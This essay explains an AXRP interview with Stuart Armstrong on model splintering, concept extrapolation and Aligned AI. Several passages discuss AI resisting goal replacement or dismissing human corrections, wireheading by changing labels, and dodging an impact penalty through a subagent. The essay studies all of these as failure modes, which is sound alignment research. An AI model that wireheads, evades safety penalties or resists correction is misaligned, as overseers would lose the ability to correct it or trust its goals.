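# Stuart Armstrong on concept extrapolation and model splintering: AXRP episode 18

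## The interview, its guest and the founding of Aligned AI

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is hosted by Daniel Filan and features long interviews with people who study how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe for humanity, and how to prevent one. The guest on episode 18, released on 3 September 2022, was Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher formerly at the University of Oxford and by then at a start-up called Aligned AI.

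They discussed AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including in circumstances nobody foresaw. Armstrong thinks the difficulty lies mostly in concepts. People express what they want in terms such as "human", "happy" or "safe", which work well enough in ordinary life. But nobody has defined these terms for every possible future, and a powerful AI could bring about very odd ones. Sometimes a new model of the world separates features that used to go together, so a concept or goal built on them becomes ambiguous. Armstrong calls this model splintering. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept from the situations where people defined it to more general ones. When values or preferences rest on the concept, this is called value extrapolation.

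In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan asked how concept extrapolation related to preventing doom from AI, and Armstrong answered that he saw it as "the very center of it". Filan spent much of the remaining time on whether that could be right, asking whether an AI could pick the sensible extensions of a concept out of the endless silly ones, and by what procedure.

### The terms the argument needs

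A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The robot has an internal model of the flat, and the properties that model uses to describe the world, such as the colour of the floor or the distance to the nearest wall, are its features. The robot's reward function, which sets its goal, is a rule for scoring outcomes, such as one point for each gram of dust in the bag. The makers can train the robot in only a limited number of homes. If they use two hundred carpeted flats in one city, those flats make up the training distribution, the range of situations the training examples come from, and a barn is well outside it.

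Suppose that in all two hundred flats the dust gathered along the walls. A robot that had learned to follow walls would score as well as one that had learned to look for dust, and the makers could not tell them apart until a customer spilled flour in the middle of a kitchen. The wall-follower would then keep following the walls efficiently and miss the flour. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong's own example was CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin lay at the far right of the level during training. The agents mostly learned to go right, and they ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

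Wireheading means taking control of a measure of success, such as a label or a sensor, instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. A pupil who changes the marks in the school's register is doing something similar. Armstrong described a toy version to Filan. An AI learns from pictures of faces in which the smiling people are labelled "happy" and the others "sad", with the label written on the image, and its reward depends on the label. Once it can change the label, it starts to produce unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. Expression and label always matched in the training pictures, so the AI could not learn from them which one mattered.

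### Armstrong's route to the idea

Filan introduced Armstrong as a former senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for studying humanity's long-term prospects. Armstrong had worked there on AI safety and on "how to spread between galaxies by disassembling the planet Mercury". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, lists among his topics how to map humanity's "partially defined values" into the goals of an AI. It also mentions his best-known work, a collaboration with the AI company DeepMind on interruptibility, which concerns AI systems that people can safely stop.

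Armstrong has since been fairly blunt about the limits of that line of research. An AI that is indifferent to its off switch will not try to stop anyone from pressing it, but it also has no reason to preserve the switch and might melt it down for some other use. To do better, the AI would have to understand what the switch is for and extrapolate that purpose to situations its designers never considered.

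A second strand was an attempt to build a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome, from one person's scattered preferences. An earlier Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, described the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour. Armstrong left most of the inferring to the AI, but people had to supply the right assumptions and definitions because, as he reminded Filan, he had argued in a paper that observations alone do not yield values. The old agenda came up again in the interview when Filan pressed him on how an AI would discard absurd extensions of a preference. Part of his answer was meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's own preferences should be like or how they should change.

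In 2020 Armstrong began posting about model splintering. His emphasis shifted from people's preferences to the concepts they use to express them, and to what happens to those concepts when the underlying model changes.

The company grew out of a collaboration with Rebecca Gorman, who was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong, according to a profile of her in Fortune (2023). They launched Aligned AI in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose alongside its commercial one. Its public purpose, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, was to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation. Gorman became chief executive and Armstrong chief research officer, or "head boffin", as Filan put it.

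Filan does not ask why Armstrong left the institute, and Armstrong does not bring it up. Only Filan's introduction mentions the former post. Armstrong mentions the commercial side once, when he explains that the team began with image classification partly because it might sell, which mattered for "getting these methods out into the world". The founders' reasons for starting the company appear in what they wrote that spring, not in the interview.

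### The case for a company

Armstrong set out the reasoning at the start of a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, which ran from 1 to 4 March 2022. AI safety research, he wrote, has a bottleneck, and the bottleneck is how to extrapolate values from one context to another. Solving that is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Few people work on it directly, although it overlaps with established fields such as transfer learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and the founders had needed to come up with most of the key concepts themselves. They took their success in doing so as a sign that the problem was tractable. The final reason was about delivery: a solution that never reaches the people who build powerful AI does not make anyone safer. (A talk notice from London Futurists, a discussion group, has the company naming two bottlenecks, with "deducing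 human values" as the other.)

The argument for "necessary" is that some situations are morally underdefined, meaning that existing human values do not yet settle what ought to happen in them, and an AI powerful enough to bring such situations about needs some way of carrying human values into them. The argument in the founding post for the bolder claim, "almost sufficient", is that value extrapolation lets an AI draw correct conclusions from imperfect human data. Armstrong gave an example in the question session. An AI trained on videos of happy people may conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more such videos. The second goal fits the training data better, but the AI would be safer if it also considered the first and pursued both. The company was working towards this.

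If "value extrapolation" means drawing the correct conclusions about human values in every new situation, then it nearly suffices for alignment because it is nearly the same thing. The important claim is then that value extrapolation is tractable, and the founders had the least support for that claim.

Gorman recalled that when she and Armstrong were still research collaborators, she would ask him how alignment research was going to get into actual AI systems. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and the like would build it in, and she would reply, "But what about everybody else?" They founded Aligned AI to address that question. Gorman also saw the company as a way to recruit. Many talented people take well-paid jobs in order to give the money away, and a company could offer them both a salary and useful work.

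The founders wanted alignment methods to be in use throughout the software world before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they planned to begin by offering alignment as a service for more limited systems. They argued that value extrapolation "scales down as well as up", and that ordinary businesses would also pay for algorithms that don't misbehave as soon as conditions change, and that become cautious and ask for guidance in ambiguous cases.

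Readers of the founding post liked the idea more than the sales plan. One thought that companies would be slow to buy an unfamiliar service and suggested bundling it with things they already paid for, such as checks for bias and privacy problems. Another suggested a partnership with a firm that sold those checks. The founders agreed. A third reader worried that the immediate business of deployment would crowd out work on problems specific to AGI. Another asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters and roughly what it would charge, and was told to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

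### What had changed?

The sharpest criticism under the founding post was that it didn't explain why alignment now looked solvable. One reader asked Armstrong to explain this briefly and say what had changed. Another, who had followed his work for years, called this the key detail missing from the post and voted it down. This reader would have been happy with an announcement that Armstrong had some good ideas and a commercial use for them. But the reader objected that the post suggested he now knew how to build aligned AI, by a route people in the field had been arguing about for years, without saying what was different this time.

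Armstrong gave two reasons. First, the problem felt central to alignment in a way his earlier approaches had not, so progress on it would be progress on alignment generally, and finding one error would not make all the work useless. Second, the founders had already produced some key concepts, which suggested that more would follow.

Neither of these is a new result, and the complaint seems fair as of February 2022. By the time of the interview, the company had published a benchmark based on the labelled faces, and Armstrong had learned something from the work on images about which features an AI should expect to stop occurring together. He was also more guarded about the prospects than the founding post had been. He told Filan that no theory shows that concept extrapolation is doable or that it has to fail.

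Another reader doubted that the idea was new. Years earlier the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scheme extrapolates the person and then takes the values from the idealised result, a process he thought could easily drift towards a bad outcome. His own scheme starts from features in a model of the world and extends them to other models, and it can begin without any knowledge of human psychology. Although the starting points differ, it is harder to say whether the results would, and at least one participant still thought the two were basically the same idea.

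The most useful exchange began when a reader asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved. Armstrong answered that one would have to understand the inside of the algorithm and prove theorems about it, since good behaviour would not be enough. He compared this to NASA's position in 1968, when nobody had landed on the moon but engineers had solved many of the component problems, trusted the physics, and could probe the plan by asking, for instance, what would happen if the lunar surface conducted electricity in some unusual way. For value extrapolation, he wanted success wherever a full test is possible, such as with an AI that runs a school from a list of moral principles, and success on the testable parts of harder cases. He also wanted strong theory about the extreme cases, determined attempts to break the method, and a look inside the AI to check that it works as expected. The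 reader pointed out that everybody in alignment already wants most of this. Armstrong conceded that the list was not very novel, but it can still be used as a standard for judging the company's later experiments.

### After 2022

The Future of Humanity Institute closed not long after Armstrong left. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) recounts that on 16 April 2024 a landing page and a four-paragraph statement announcing the closure replaced the institute's website.

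Aligned AI did bring products to market. According to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a university profile, the company turned ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI, alignment methods that Gorman co-developed, into patents and products. In March 2023 the founders and two co-authors argued on the OECD's website that the EU's AI Act should deal with systems that manipulate people's preferences. Armstrong and Gorman were still publishing together in early 2025, when they wrote about a version of GPT-4o that had gone wrong after further training.

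The company's later history is less clear. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, posted on 31 August 2026 as part of a series called *Value Generalisation Program*, Armstrong (2026) proposes "either a research program or a commercial entity" to work on value generalisation, his newer name for much the same problem. He cites ACE as an earlier success but does not mention Aligned AI, and he discusses investors, staff and governance as matters still to arrange.

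Armstrong's reasons for having a company have changed. In 2022 he wanted one to spread the methods. He still hopes to sell the resulting systems if that turns out to be safe, but he now expects that research on extending values will also make AI more capable, and that nobody will be able to separate the two effects. A company can keep a dangerous discovery secret, or license it to someone trustworthy, more easily than an academic group can. But a company also has a profit motive, so he would give an independent ethics board ownership of its intellectual property and the power to block its use. He does not think this is enough, because investors want returns and he does not expect to be immune to the pressure himself. He also reads OpenAI's history as showing that a board has little power if the staff are ready to leave together for a partner firm. He would therefore also let the board take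 the dangerous work out of the company and have the company make money from the safer ideas it had set aside.

In the 2026 post, Armstrong writes that the whole case rests on "a judgement call" that it makes sense to treat all these failures as a single problem and attack it directly. The post is franker on this point than anything from the founding year. He says the way to find out is to try it and see whether the framework succeeds quickly or breaks up into unconnected problems.

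## How concepts break down and how Armstrong would extend them

Armstrong argues that many failures share one underlying problem, and he starts with the history of physics, where people have already carried old concepts into new theories. On AXRP he gave the example of energy. Relativity changed what the word means, but the new concept clearly continues the old one, and nobody had to choose among rival versions. Temperature, however, began as the difference between a hot day and a cold one and now has two successors. One is a physical quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and the other is a felt sensation, which neuroscience studies. The two usually agree, but someone with a fever can shiver in a warm room. A heating system meant to keep that person "warm" could then go by either the room's temperature or how the person feels.

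The Greek elements fared worse, because Armstrong could find no modern version of "air" or "fire" as the ancients understood them, although the ancients' prediction that a rock will fall if you toss it into a pond still holds. Filan objected that he still talks about air and fire, and that people mostly agree on which stuff is which. Armstrong asked whether that would be true on another planet, and Filan replied that he wasn't on one. That is a fair answer for a person, but a powerful AI could pursue its goals in places where nobody has had to use these words before.

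Moral concepts break down too. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the definition of death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because everything else about death reliably followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors have since moved to brain death, and a technology for rebuilding brains would force another change. According to the primer, this happens because nearly all human concepts, apart from mathematical ones, stand for bundles of correlated features that can stop occurring together.

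Armstrong has also imagined Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, a concept that has since split into reputation, chastity, integrity, revenge and several other things. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead wouldn't help, because those will splinter too. He needed a good way to extend the concept he had. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which contradicted what the original authors intended but followed from the phrase by what he called "a relatively straight line".

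Armstrong was careful not to rely too heavily on the example of physics. Older concepts in physics approximate a simple underlying theory, so the right way to extend them already exists and can be discovered. He doesn't think human values are pieces of any such theory.

### Gases and red cubes

In 2020 Armstrong formalized the idea, defining a model as a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments the model covers, each a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of some facts given others. For a gas in an ordinary room, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and E contains everyday temperatures and pressures. Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the four quantities from the other three.

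A model M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗} is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covers and predicts at least as well, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong compares the two using a map q from each environment in the new model to the corresponding environment in the old one. Van der Waals's gas law, for instance, needs an extra feature, the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions are one environment in the old model but two in the new one. The map q drops the extra feature, so it sends both to the same old environment.

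Suppose a controller has a reward function, R, for keeping the pressure in a tank near some target. When its model improves, it needs a new reward function, R∗. Armstrong calls R∗ a refactoring of R if R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every new environment e∗ that has an old counterpart q(e∗), so that each of these environments gets the same score as its counterpart. Pressure is still a feature in the new model, so the controller can carry on as before and its reward function doesn't splinter.

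The equation puts no condition on environments that have no old counterpart. Armstrong showed what can go wrong there with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which a machine sorts "rubes" (red, smooth cubes) from "bleggs" (blue, furred eggs). Its reward is the number of red objects. In training, every red object is also smooth, so a rule that counts smooth objects gives the same score. The two rules give different scores once red cubes with fur arrive.

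| Rule | Training: 3 red smooth cubes, 2 blue furred eggs | Later: 3 red smooth cubes, 2 red furred cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 3 | 5 |
| Count smooth objects | 3 | 3 |
| Half of each count | 3 | 4 |

All three rules are refactorings of the original reward, and so is any other weighted mixture whose weights add up to one. The reward has splintered, because sensible refactorings of it now disagree. Some of the mixtures are perverse. One of Armstrong's rules gives a point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth and half for not glowing in the dark, and takes a point away for being red. Each rube in training still scores one. Even if the machine later saw only an object's colour, it would treat a red object as a rube, because it has learned that red things are smooth cubes that don't glow. Nobody would discover from its behaviour that the rule penalises red.

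The word "sensible" is the weak point of this definition. A rule that counts every red object except a particular one that has just arrived also matches the training scores perfectly. If such rules were allowed, even an exact copy of a training cube would splinter the reward. So Armstrong allows only "natural" refactorings, which roughly match the old reward and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. He conceded that this was loose. Whether a definition is simple depends on which features the model has. A rule about temperature is short if the model records temperature, but clumsier if it records the deviation from some standard temperature. Filan's objection about the length of the Bitcoin blockchain was directed at this part of the definition.

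The formalism does lead Armstrong to one piece of advice that is easy to miss without it. He wants an AI to check each new model directly against the training environment, not against its own latest reading of the goal. Suppose an AI notices only colour when it leaves training. It carries "count red objects" into the wider world, and when it later learns to notice shape, it goes on counting red objects. Each step seems natural, but together they hide an ambiguity that was there from the start. If the AI had gone straight from the training data to the fuller model, it would have found two candidates for what to count, red objects and cubes, with nothing to decide between them.

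### Generating candidates, then choosing

In concept extrapolation, the AI first generates candidate extensions of a concept and then chooses among them, or finds some way to act well without choosing. Armstrong told Filan that critics tend to worry about choosing, while he thinks the harder task is "having the right extrapolation as a candidate". Most machine learning systems produce a single answer. Ensembles, which are several models trained side by side, produce a few. Bayesian methods consider a vast number, but their designers have to say in advance how likely each one is, which Armstrong called a bit of a cheat.

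The AI that learned from videos of happy people might only want to make more such videos. But if it had a decent model of the world, it would know that there are real people whose moods correspond to what is on the screen. Armstrong said he had not proved it, but his "strong belief" was that the goal of making those people happy ranks some way below the goal of making videos in fit or simplicity, and far above interpretations that tie the reward to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, people could define happiness largely by pointing at examples instead of writing out an enormous definition.

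The system cannot generate every possible candidate, though. Armstrong described a simple task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer can find hundreds, since each curve of each digit is enough to give the answer. The system should use the other data it sees to decide which features to treat separately. If it sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it should separate the top digit from the bottom digit, and if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate the halves. On this account, the system learns from unlabelled data where a concept is liable to break, so an AI that has never seen the relevant kind of break may not produce the candidate it needs.

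For the second stage, Armstrong proposed the conservative mix. He argued that people's values mostly have diminishing returns, which lets people combine things they cannot rank. Hardly anyone could say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers they might give do not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

Logarithms have the same effect. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between videos of happy people and actual happy people, and it maximises log x + log(100 − x), where x is the amount it spends on videos. Using natural logarithms, the total peaks at about 7.8 when x = 50, falls to about 6.8 at x = 90 and drops without limit as x approaches 100, so the AI will always devote some resources to actual people. If each unit spent on videos produced ten of them instead of one, an AI that simply added up videos and happy people would spend everything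 on videos. With logarithms, the factor of ten only adds a constant to the total, so the peak stays at x = 50.

Half the world's resources would still go on pointless videos, which is much better than all of them but hard to call a success. The good candidate's share also shrinks as the list grows. If ninety-nine silly candidates and one good one each required separate resources, an equal split would give the good one a hundredth. Filan made the general point that somebody has to filter out the crazy extensions, and Armstrong agreed that a list of two was a simplification. He described the mix as "more a placeholder than a full method", and said it does not really work for goals that directly oppose each other.

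The AI could also ask people. Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for today's systems, which are much less clever than the people they ask. *Reward splintering for AI design* sketches a later approach in which the AI checks with people at first, continues alone once they can no longer guide it, and settles for a conservative mix of the possible answers when even people's meta-preferences leave several open.

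One reader who admired the idea couldn't work out how the AI would ask people what they meant. An image classifier can show someone a few pictures, but an advanced AI may find that an inscrutable abstraction has split into two others, and nobody knows how to write code that asks a human about that split. The designers could make the AI want to find out what people meant and let it word the question itself. But then, the reader pointed out, the question no longer protects against a fault in what the AI wants. This seems to me the most serious practical difficulty with the second stage, and the conservative mix only partly avoids it.

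### The argument for putting this at the centre

Shortly before the interview, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to carry over to new situations much better than its goals do. Armstrong built on this warning, arguing that an AI becomes more capable largely by improving its model of the world, and that a goal written in terms of the old model may then mean something else, or nothing definite. He expects things to "go hideously wrong" if the goal stays as it was. Changing the goal along with the model solves part of the alignment problem.

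He also argued that many partial safety methods need the same repair. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The formula is meant to capture power, and in ordinary situations it does. With some difficulty, Armstrong constructed a case in which an AI got round the penalty by using a subagent, a second machine acting on its behalf, so that the formula no longer measured the AI's power. An AI that could extend the concept of power itself would not have that loophole, and the same would be true for methods that rely on "side effect" or "low impact".

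In *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides from his Oxford years, Armstrong applied this to ten topics in AI safety, ending with "the whole friendly AI problem". Rohin Shah, who summarised the idea for a newsletter, *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*, agreed that it seemed to underlie many other problems in the field. Armstrong warned at the time that cure-alls cure nothing. The slides only describe the ten problems in the same terms, which doesn't mean that one method would solve them all. The subagent case is better evidence, because a particular formula failed in a particular way and it is fairly clear what a good extension would have to get right.

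Armstrong would rather study the step from one imperfect model to the next than start from an ideal, such as a reasoner that considers every possible program, and try to approximate it, as many theoretical approaches do. Nobody has a complete moral theory to approximate, but people do recognise improvements, and they may never need a theory that covers every possible universe. An ideal reasoner could also pass from classical to quantum physics without registering anything unusual, because it only adjusts probabilities. A system that watches for splintering would detect that the change called for caution.

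### Idealised people and replaceable goals

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would follow the wishes of idealised people. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people shared them, and the scheme is a target for someone already extremely confident of being able to align an AI with something complicated. Armstrong is trying to supply some of that ability. An AI has to know what counts as a person before it can idealise one, and "person" is the sort of concept he expects to splinter.

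Yudkowsky's proposal also has to combine the wishes of many people, which concept extrapolation need not do. When a reader raised the difficulties of aggregating values, Armstrong replied that one could use his approach to define an AI with little power or impact without aggregating them.

A corrigible AI allows people to correct it. Filan asked how corrigibility related to concept extrapolation, and Armstrong answered that it was "both not related at all and very related". It is related because corrigibility extends a familiar concept, the well-intentioned assistant, to machines far more capable than any assistant has been. But the usual methods, including Armstrong's own earlier ones, replace an AI's goal with another. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, so the designers have to add something that removes that reason. Armstrong instead wants the AI to start with a process for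 extending its values, so that in hindsight each change looks like learning more about a goal it already had. The AI then has a reason to listen to corrections, because they give it information about that goal.

The AI can lose that reason. Armstrong said that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards the real human values, so an AI that believed it had found those values could conclude that the people correcting it were mistaken. Little would be lost if the AI was right, but if it had extended a concept badly, people would want to be able to replace its goal, and this approach gives the AI no particular reason to let them.

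### Doubts about the formalism

A commenter on the 2020 post doubted that it described a single phenomenon. Suppose a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour. When it sees a white cat, it is well outside its training distribution, but it has not revised its features or its probabilities. The commenter suggested that splintering is a change a system makes to itself, which is different from encountering unfamiliar data.

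Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for handling one case might well help with the other. The commenter replied that it mattered for prevention, because in the first case the designers might improve the environment or add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, while in the second they might change how the system learns. The commenter agreed that once the trouble had started, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the AI itself could do at that point without being switched off.

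Armstrong's definition of refinement covers the case where the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows, as when white cats appear. But the person analysing the classifier sees that growth, while the classifier itself has no record of where its training stopped and will label the white cat a dog without flagging a problem. Armstrong's remedy needs a system that can detect the change, which many systems can't do.

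Armstrong later recast the formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them, and his slides end with a list of the new framework's shortcomings. Features and improvements to Q do not fit well into it, so the transitions between models are "not so easy to understand", although understandable transitions were one of the four things he had wanted from the formalism.

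*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* found a related gap. In this version, a relation between two models can only mark a pair of possible worlds, one from each model, as compatible or incompatible, whereas Q assigns degrees of likelihood. Two worlds may be compatible but almost never occur together, so the relation usually leaves several probability distributions open. This is a significant limitation for an AI that has to act on what is likely.

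Armstrong told Filan that the formalism might be too general, and that universality in mathematics is "cheap and easy". He could easily build toy worlds in which concept extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, so being able to express a problem in this language is little evidence that anyone can solve it. He had gained the assurance that even the strangest change of world model could be written down in one framework. He said it would take experiments to show whether the formalism was useful as more than a thinking tool.

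## Can the right extension be told from the wrong ones?

Filan's main objection began with the Bitcoin blockchain, the public ledger behind that currency. Almost every day, it grows to a length nobody has seen before. Filan pointed out that one could extend any concept in the ordinary way when the chain grows by another block, or flip it at that moment. He asked whether this meant models were splintering all the time. Armstrong agreed that they were, and that the number of possible extensions was huge and growing. He only wanted to find some that people could accept and survive.

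Filan then gave the example of wanting a high bank balance. One extension of this goal is that he will always want a high balance. Another is that he wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one from then on. Both fit everything he has done so far, but after the switch they are opposites. A conservative mix of the two handles this badly. If the balance can be anything from zero to $1,000, and the flipped goal scores a balance of x as 1,000 − x, then log x + log(1,000 − x) is highest at $500, so the AI would keep the account half full, which is a poor result by either goal.

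Armstrong accepted that the mix has this limit. He said that a goal of human flourishing combines easily with a goal of making paperclips, because a large universe has room for both, but not with a goal of causing suffering. The flipped extension therefore has to be ruled out, or given very little weight, before mixing.

Armstrong also tried to narrow the problem. He argued that hardly anyone cares about blockchains for their own sake, so an AI need only work out what Filan wants the money for, and the rest is a question of fact. Filan answered that the values behind the bank balance could flip at the same block. He wasn't suggesting that anyone has such values. He thought the boring extension was the only correct one, and he wanted to know how to write a program that would find it.

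### Emeralds and blockchains

Philosophers call this problem the "new riddle of induction", which Nelson Goodman posed in the mid-twentieth century. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Scorzato (2025) proposes a solution in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, and notes that after 70 years none has wide acceptance.

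Armstrong brought up grue. He advised ignoring such examples, as scientists do, unless there is some hint of a flip. Filan kept asking what the AI would be doing when it ignored them, and Armstrong gave several answers.

He first argued that a person who meant to run down an account on a certain date would probably have said so or made plans to cash out. Without such signs, he said, the AI should assume that the old preference continues. People do reason this way about each other. But a goal that flips without warning would also leave no signs beforehand, so their absence is evidence against such a flip only if we already think that changes of heart usually show in advance.

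Armstrong next answered that odd extensions cancel out. For every extension in which someone starts to want the opposite, there is another in which they start to want the same thing twice as much. As an example, he waved his arm and said that the movement might cause or prevent a tsunami in three years, and that people ignore both possibilities because neither is more likely.

Filan replied that X and −X average to zero. Suppose X is the value of human flourishing tomorrow on the ordinary extension, and the AI gives that extension probability p and the flipped one 1 − p. The average is then pX − (1 − p)X, or (2p − 1)X. At p = 0.99 this is 0.98X, so the AI still wants people to flourish. At p = 0.5 it is zero and the AI is indifferent, and below 0.5 the AI prefers that people not flourish.

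Armstrong then paired the extensions differently, setting "suddenly you don't value human life" against "suddenly you value it twice as much". Those are worth 0 and 2X, which average to X. A complete reversal, worth −X, has to be paired with 3X to average to X, since pairing it with 2X gives only X/2. Pairs like these give the right answer only if someone has already centred them on X. Pairs centred on zero would cancel to zero, as the two tsunamis do, which is right for the mug but wrong for human life.

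A learner with no preferences among extensions gets the even split. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If an unknown rule assigns one of k answers to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen m of them, then k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly one in k of those rules gives each possible answer. In their example, the inputs and answers are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit. One of them, "Return the number you were given", sends 0 to 0. Another, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) reduced to its remainder after division by 19, sends 0 to 9.

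If the only possible answers are "good" and "bad", then k is 2, and half of all the rules that fit the past classify human flourishing as bad on any given future day. An AI that treated those rules as equally likely would have p = 0.5 and would arrive at Filan's zero. A prior (a weighting of the possibilities before any data come in) that favours continuity prevents this, and averaging adds nothing to its effect.

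The prior also has to be fairly strong, because there is a new point on the blockchain where a flip could happen nearly every day. If each day had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a flip, the average would be multiplied by 0.998 each day. It would fall to about 48 per cent of X after a year and about 14 per cent after a thousand days.

### Where the prior could come from

When Filan said the answer must be some prior over concepts, Armstrong named simplicity as one source. A rule with a flip has to include when the flip happens, so it is longer than the rule without one, and a rule with many flips is longer still. He added that he didn't want to rely on this too much.

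He had good reason, because simplicity depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need to mention a date to define "green". Scorzato gives a more general trick, which reduces any theory, however contrived, to one short assumption. You invent a symbol Ξ that stands for everything the theory asserts, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. To prevent this, Scorzato requires each theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and requires measurements of them to come as a central value with an ordinary margin of error, which generally rules out Ξ.

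Ebtekar and colleagues favour whatever is easy to specify with the information one already has, rather than whatever is simplest in absolute terms. *Hamlet* is a long string of letters, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who owns a copy. This partly helps Armstrong. An AI that has absorbed a great deal of human writing could specify the ordinary extension of "wants a high balance" very briefly, while a reversal at a particular block in the blockchain would need extra description. But the extension that is easiest to specify may still be wrong. A preference for simplicity could rule out the reversal and still choose videos of happy people over actual happy people.

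He said he was relying more on the fact that human values don't behave like this. None of them seems to reverse for no reason, so it would be surprising if just one did. This is an argument from experience with other values, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to lessons drawn from earlier learning problems. Everyone's experience of human values comes from blockchain lengths already reached. The steadiness of other values gives an AI that already favours continuity a good reason to favour it more, but it can't supply that initial preference.

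Meta-preferences give more specific guidance. People would tend to say no if asked whether they want their values to reverse when the blockchain gets longer, and that one answer covers many possible reversals. Armstrong admitted that an AI needs some assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values before it can use the answer. The AI also has to extend the answer itself, since "don't reverse my values" could stop applying at the next block, like any other preference.

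Finally, programmers can put the knowledge in by hand, sometimes without noticing. Armstrong's example was a filter that treats list articles as likely clickbait. Clickbait is content that attracts people's attention when that isn't good for them, so the rule contains a value judgement, though the programmer may see it as a technical detail. For value extrapolation, he imagined a scoring system that penalises candidates for complexity, for reversing at random and for clashing with people's estimated meta-preferences, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Filan asked what "randomly" would mean in code. Armstrong went back to cancellation and never gave a definition.

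This last answer is the least ambitious and probably the best. Every learner needs some bias that its data did not supply, so admitting that he would build one in doesn't weaken Armstrong's position, and he is right that people could test whether it works. The blockchain example doesn't make value extrapolation impossible, just as grue doesn't make mineralogy impossible. Filan's question is harder to answer when the new features do matter. He contrasted an extra block with somebody turning off everyone's consciousness, and an AI with a plain preference for continuity might carry on as before in both cases. Armstrong said, correctly, that people can easily tell the two apart, but an AI would need the same judgement to do so.

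### A formula for wireheading

Armstrong hoped to deal with one family of bad extensions, wireheading, all at once. A wireheading AI seizes a small part of the world, while the goal people had in mind concerns a much larger part. He thought a formula might capture this difference in size without referring much to human values, and he gave a 40 per cent chance that there is one clear enough to let designers set wireheading aside. If he found it, he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation.

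The formula would be valuable because, in wireheading, the wrong candidate is both the better fit and the simpler one. But Armstrong thinks the formula probably doesn't exist. It would also have to avoid rejecting goals that really are about something small, such as keeping one particular letter safe.

### What people have managed

Armstrong takes some encouragement from the fact that people have extended their values before. He uses the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women to argue that a good extension need not already be contained in the original concept. Human feelings about fairness are jumbled, he told Filan, and almost any behaviour can be made to look fair by choosing how to tell the story. Legal equality condensed many of those feelings into something fairly simple and left others out. If people discarded legal equality and started again from the same feelings,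 they might arrive at a different concept.

He also thinks human rights have been easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear. Some of the worst fights are over embryos and fetuses, where the line isn't clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, the concept would be much harder to apply. People could respond to borderline cases by drawing the boundary generously, or by deciding not to create them.

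A reader of the company's founding post doubted that we can learn much about AI from this record. The reader argued that people extend values tolerably well when they live among many others of similar power, benefit from cooperating, and usually lose their influence if they go badly wrong, before they can do terrible things with it. Nobody knows how well they would do without those constraints. The reader also wondered what it would look like for nearly everyone to extend values badly, since people judge the outcome by the values they ended up with.

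Armstrong answered that he gave the human record little weight except as something to investigate, and that if success depends on the social setting, perhaps designers could reproduce that setting. Giving the record little weight seems right. Women who wanted the vote could campaign for it, and kept campaigning when others extended "all men" in a way that excluded them, but people living under a very powerful AI may have no such way to correct it.

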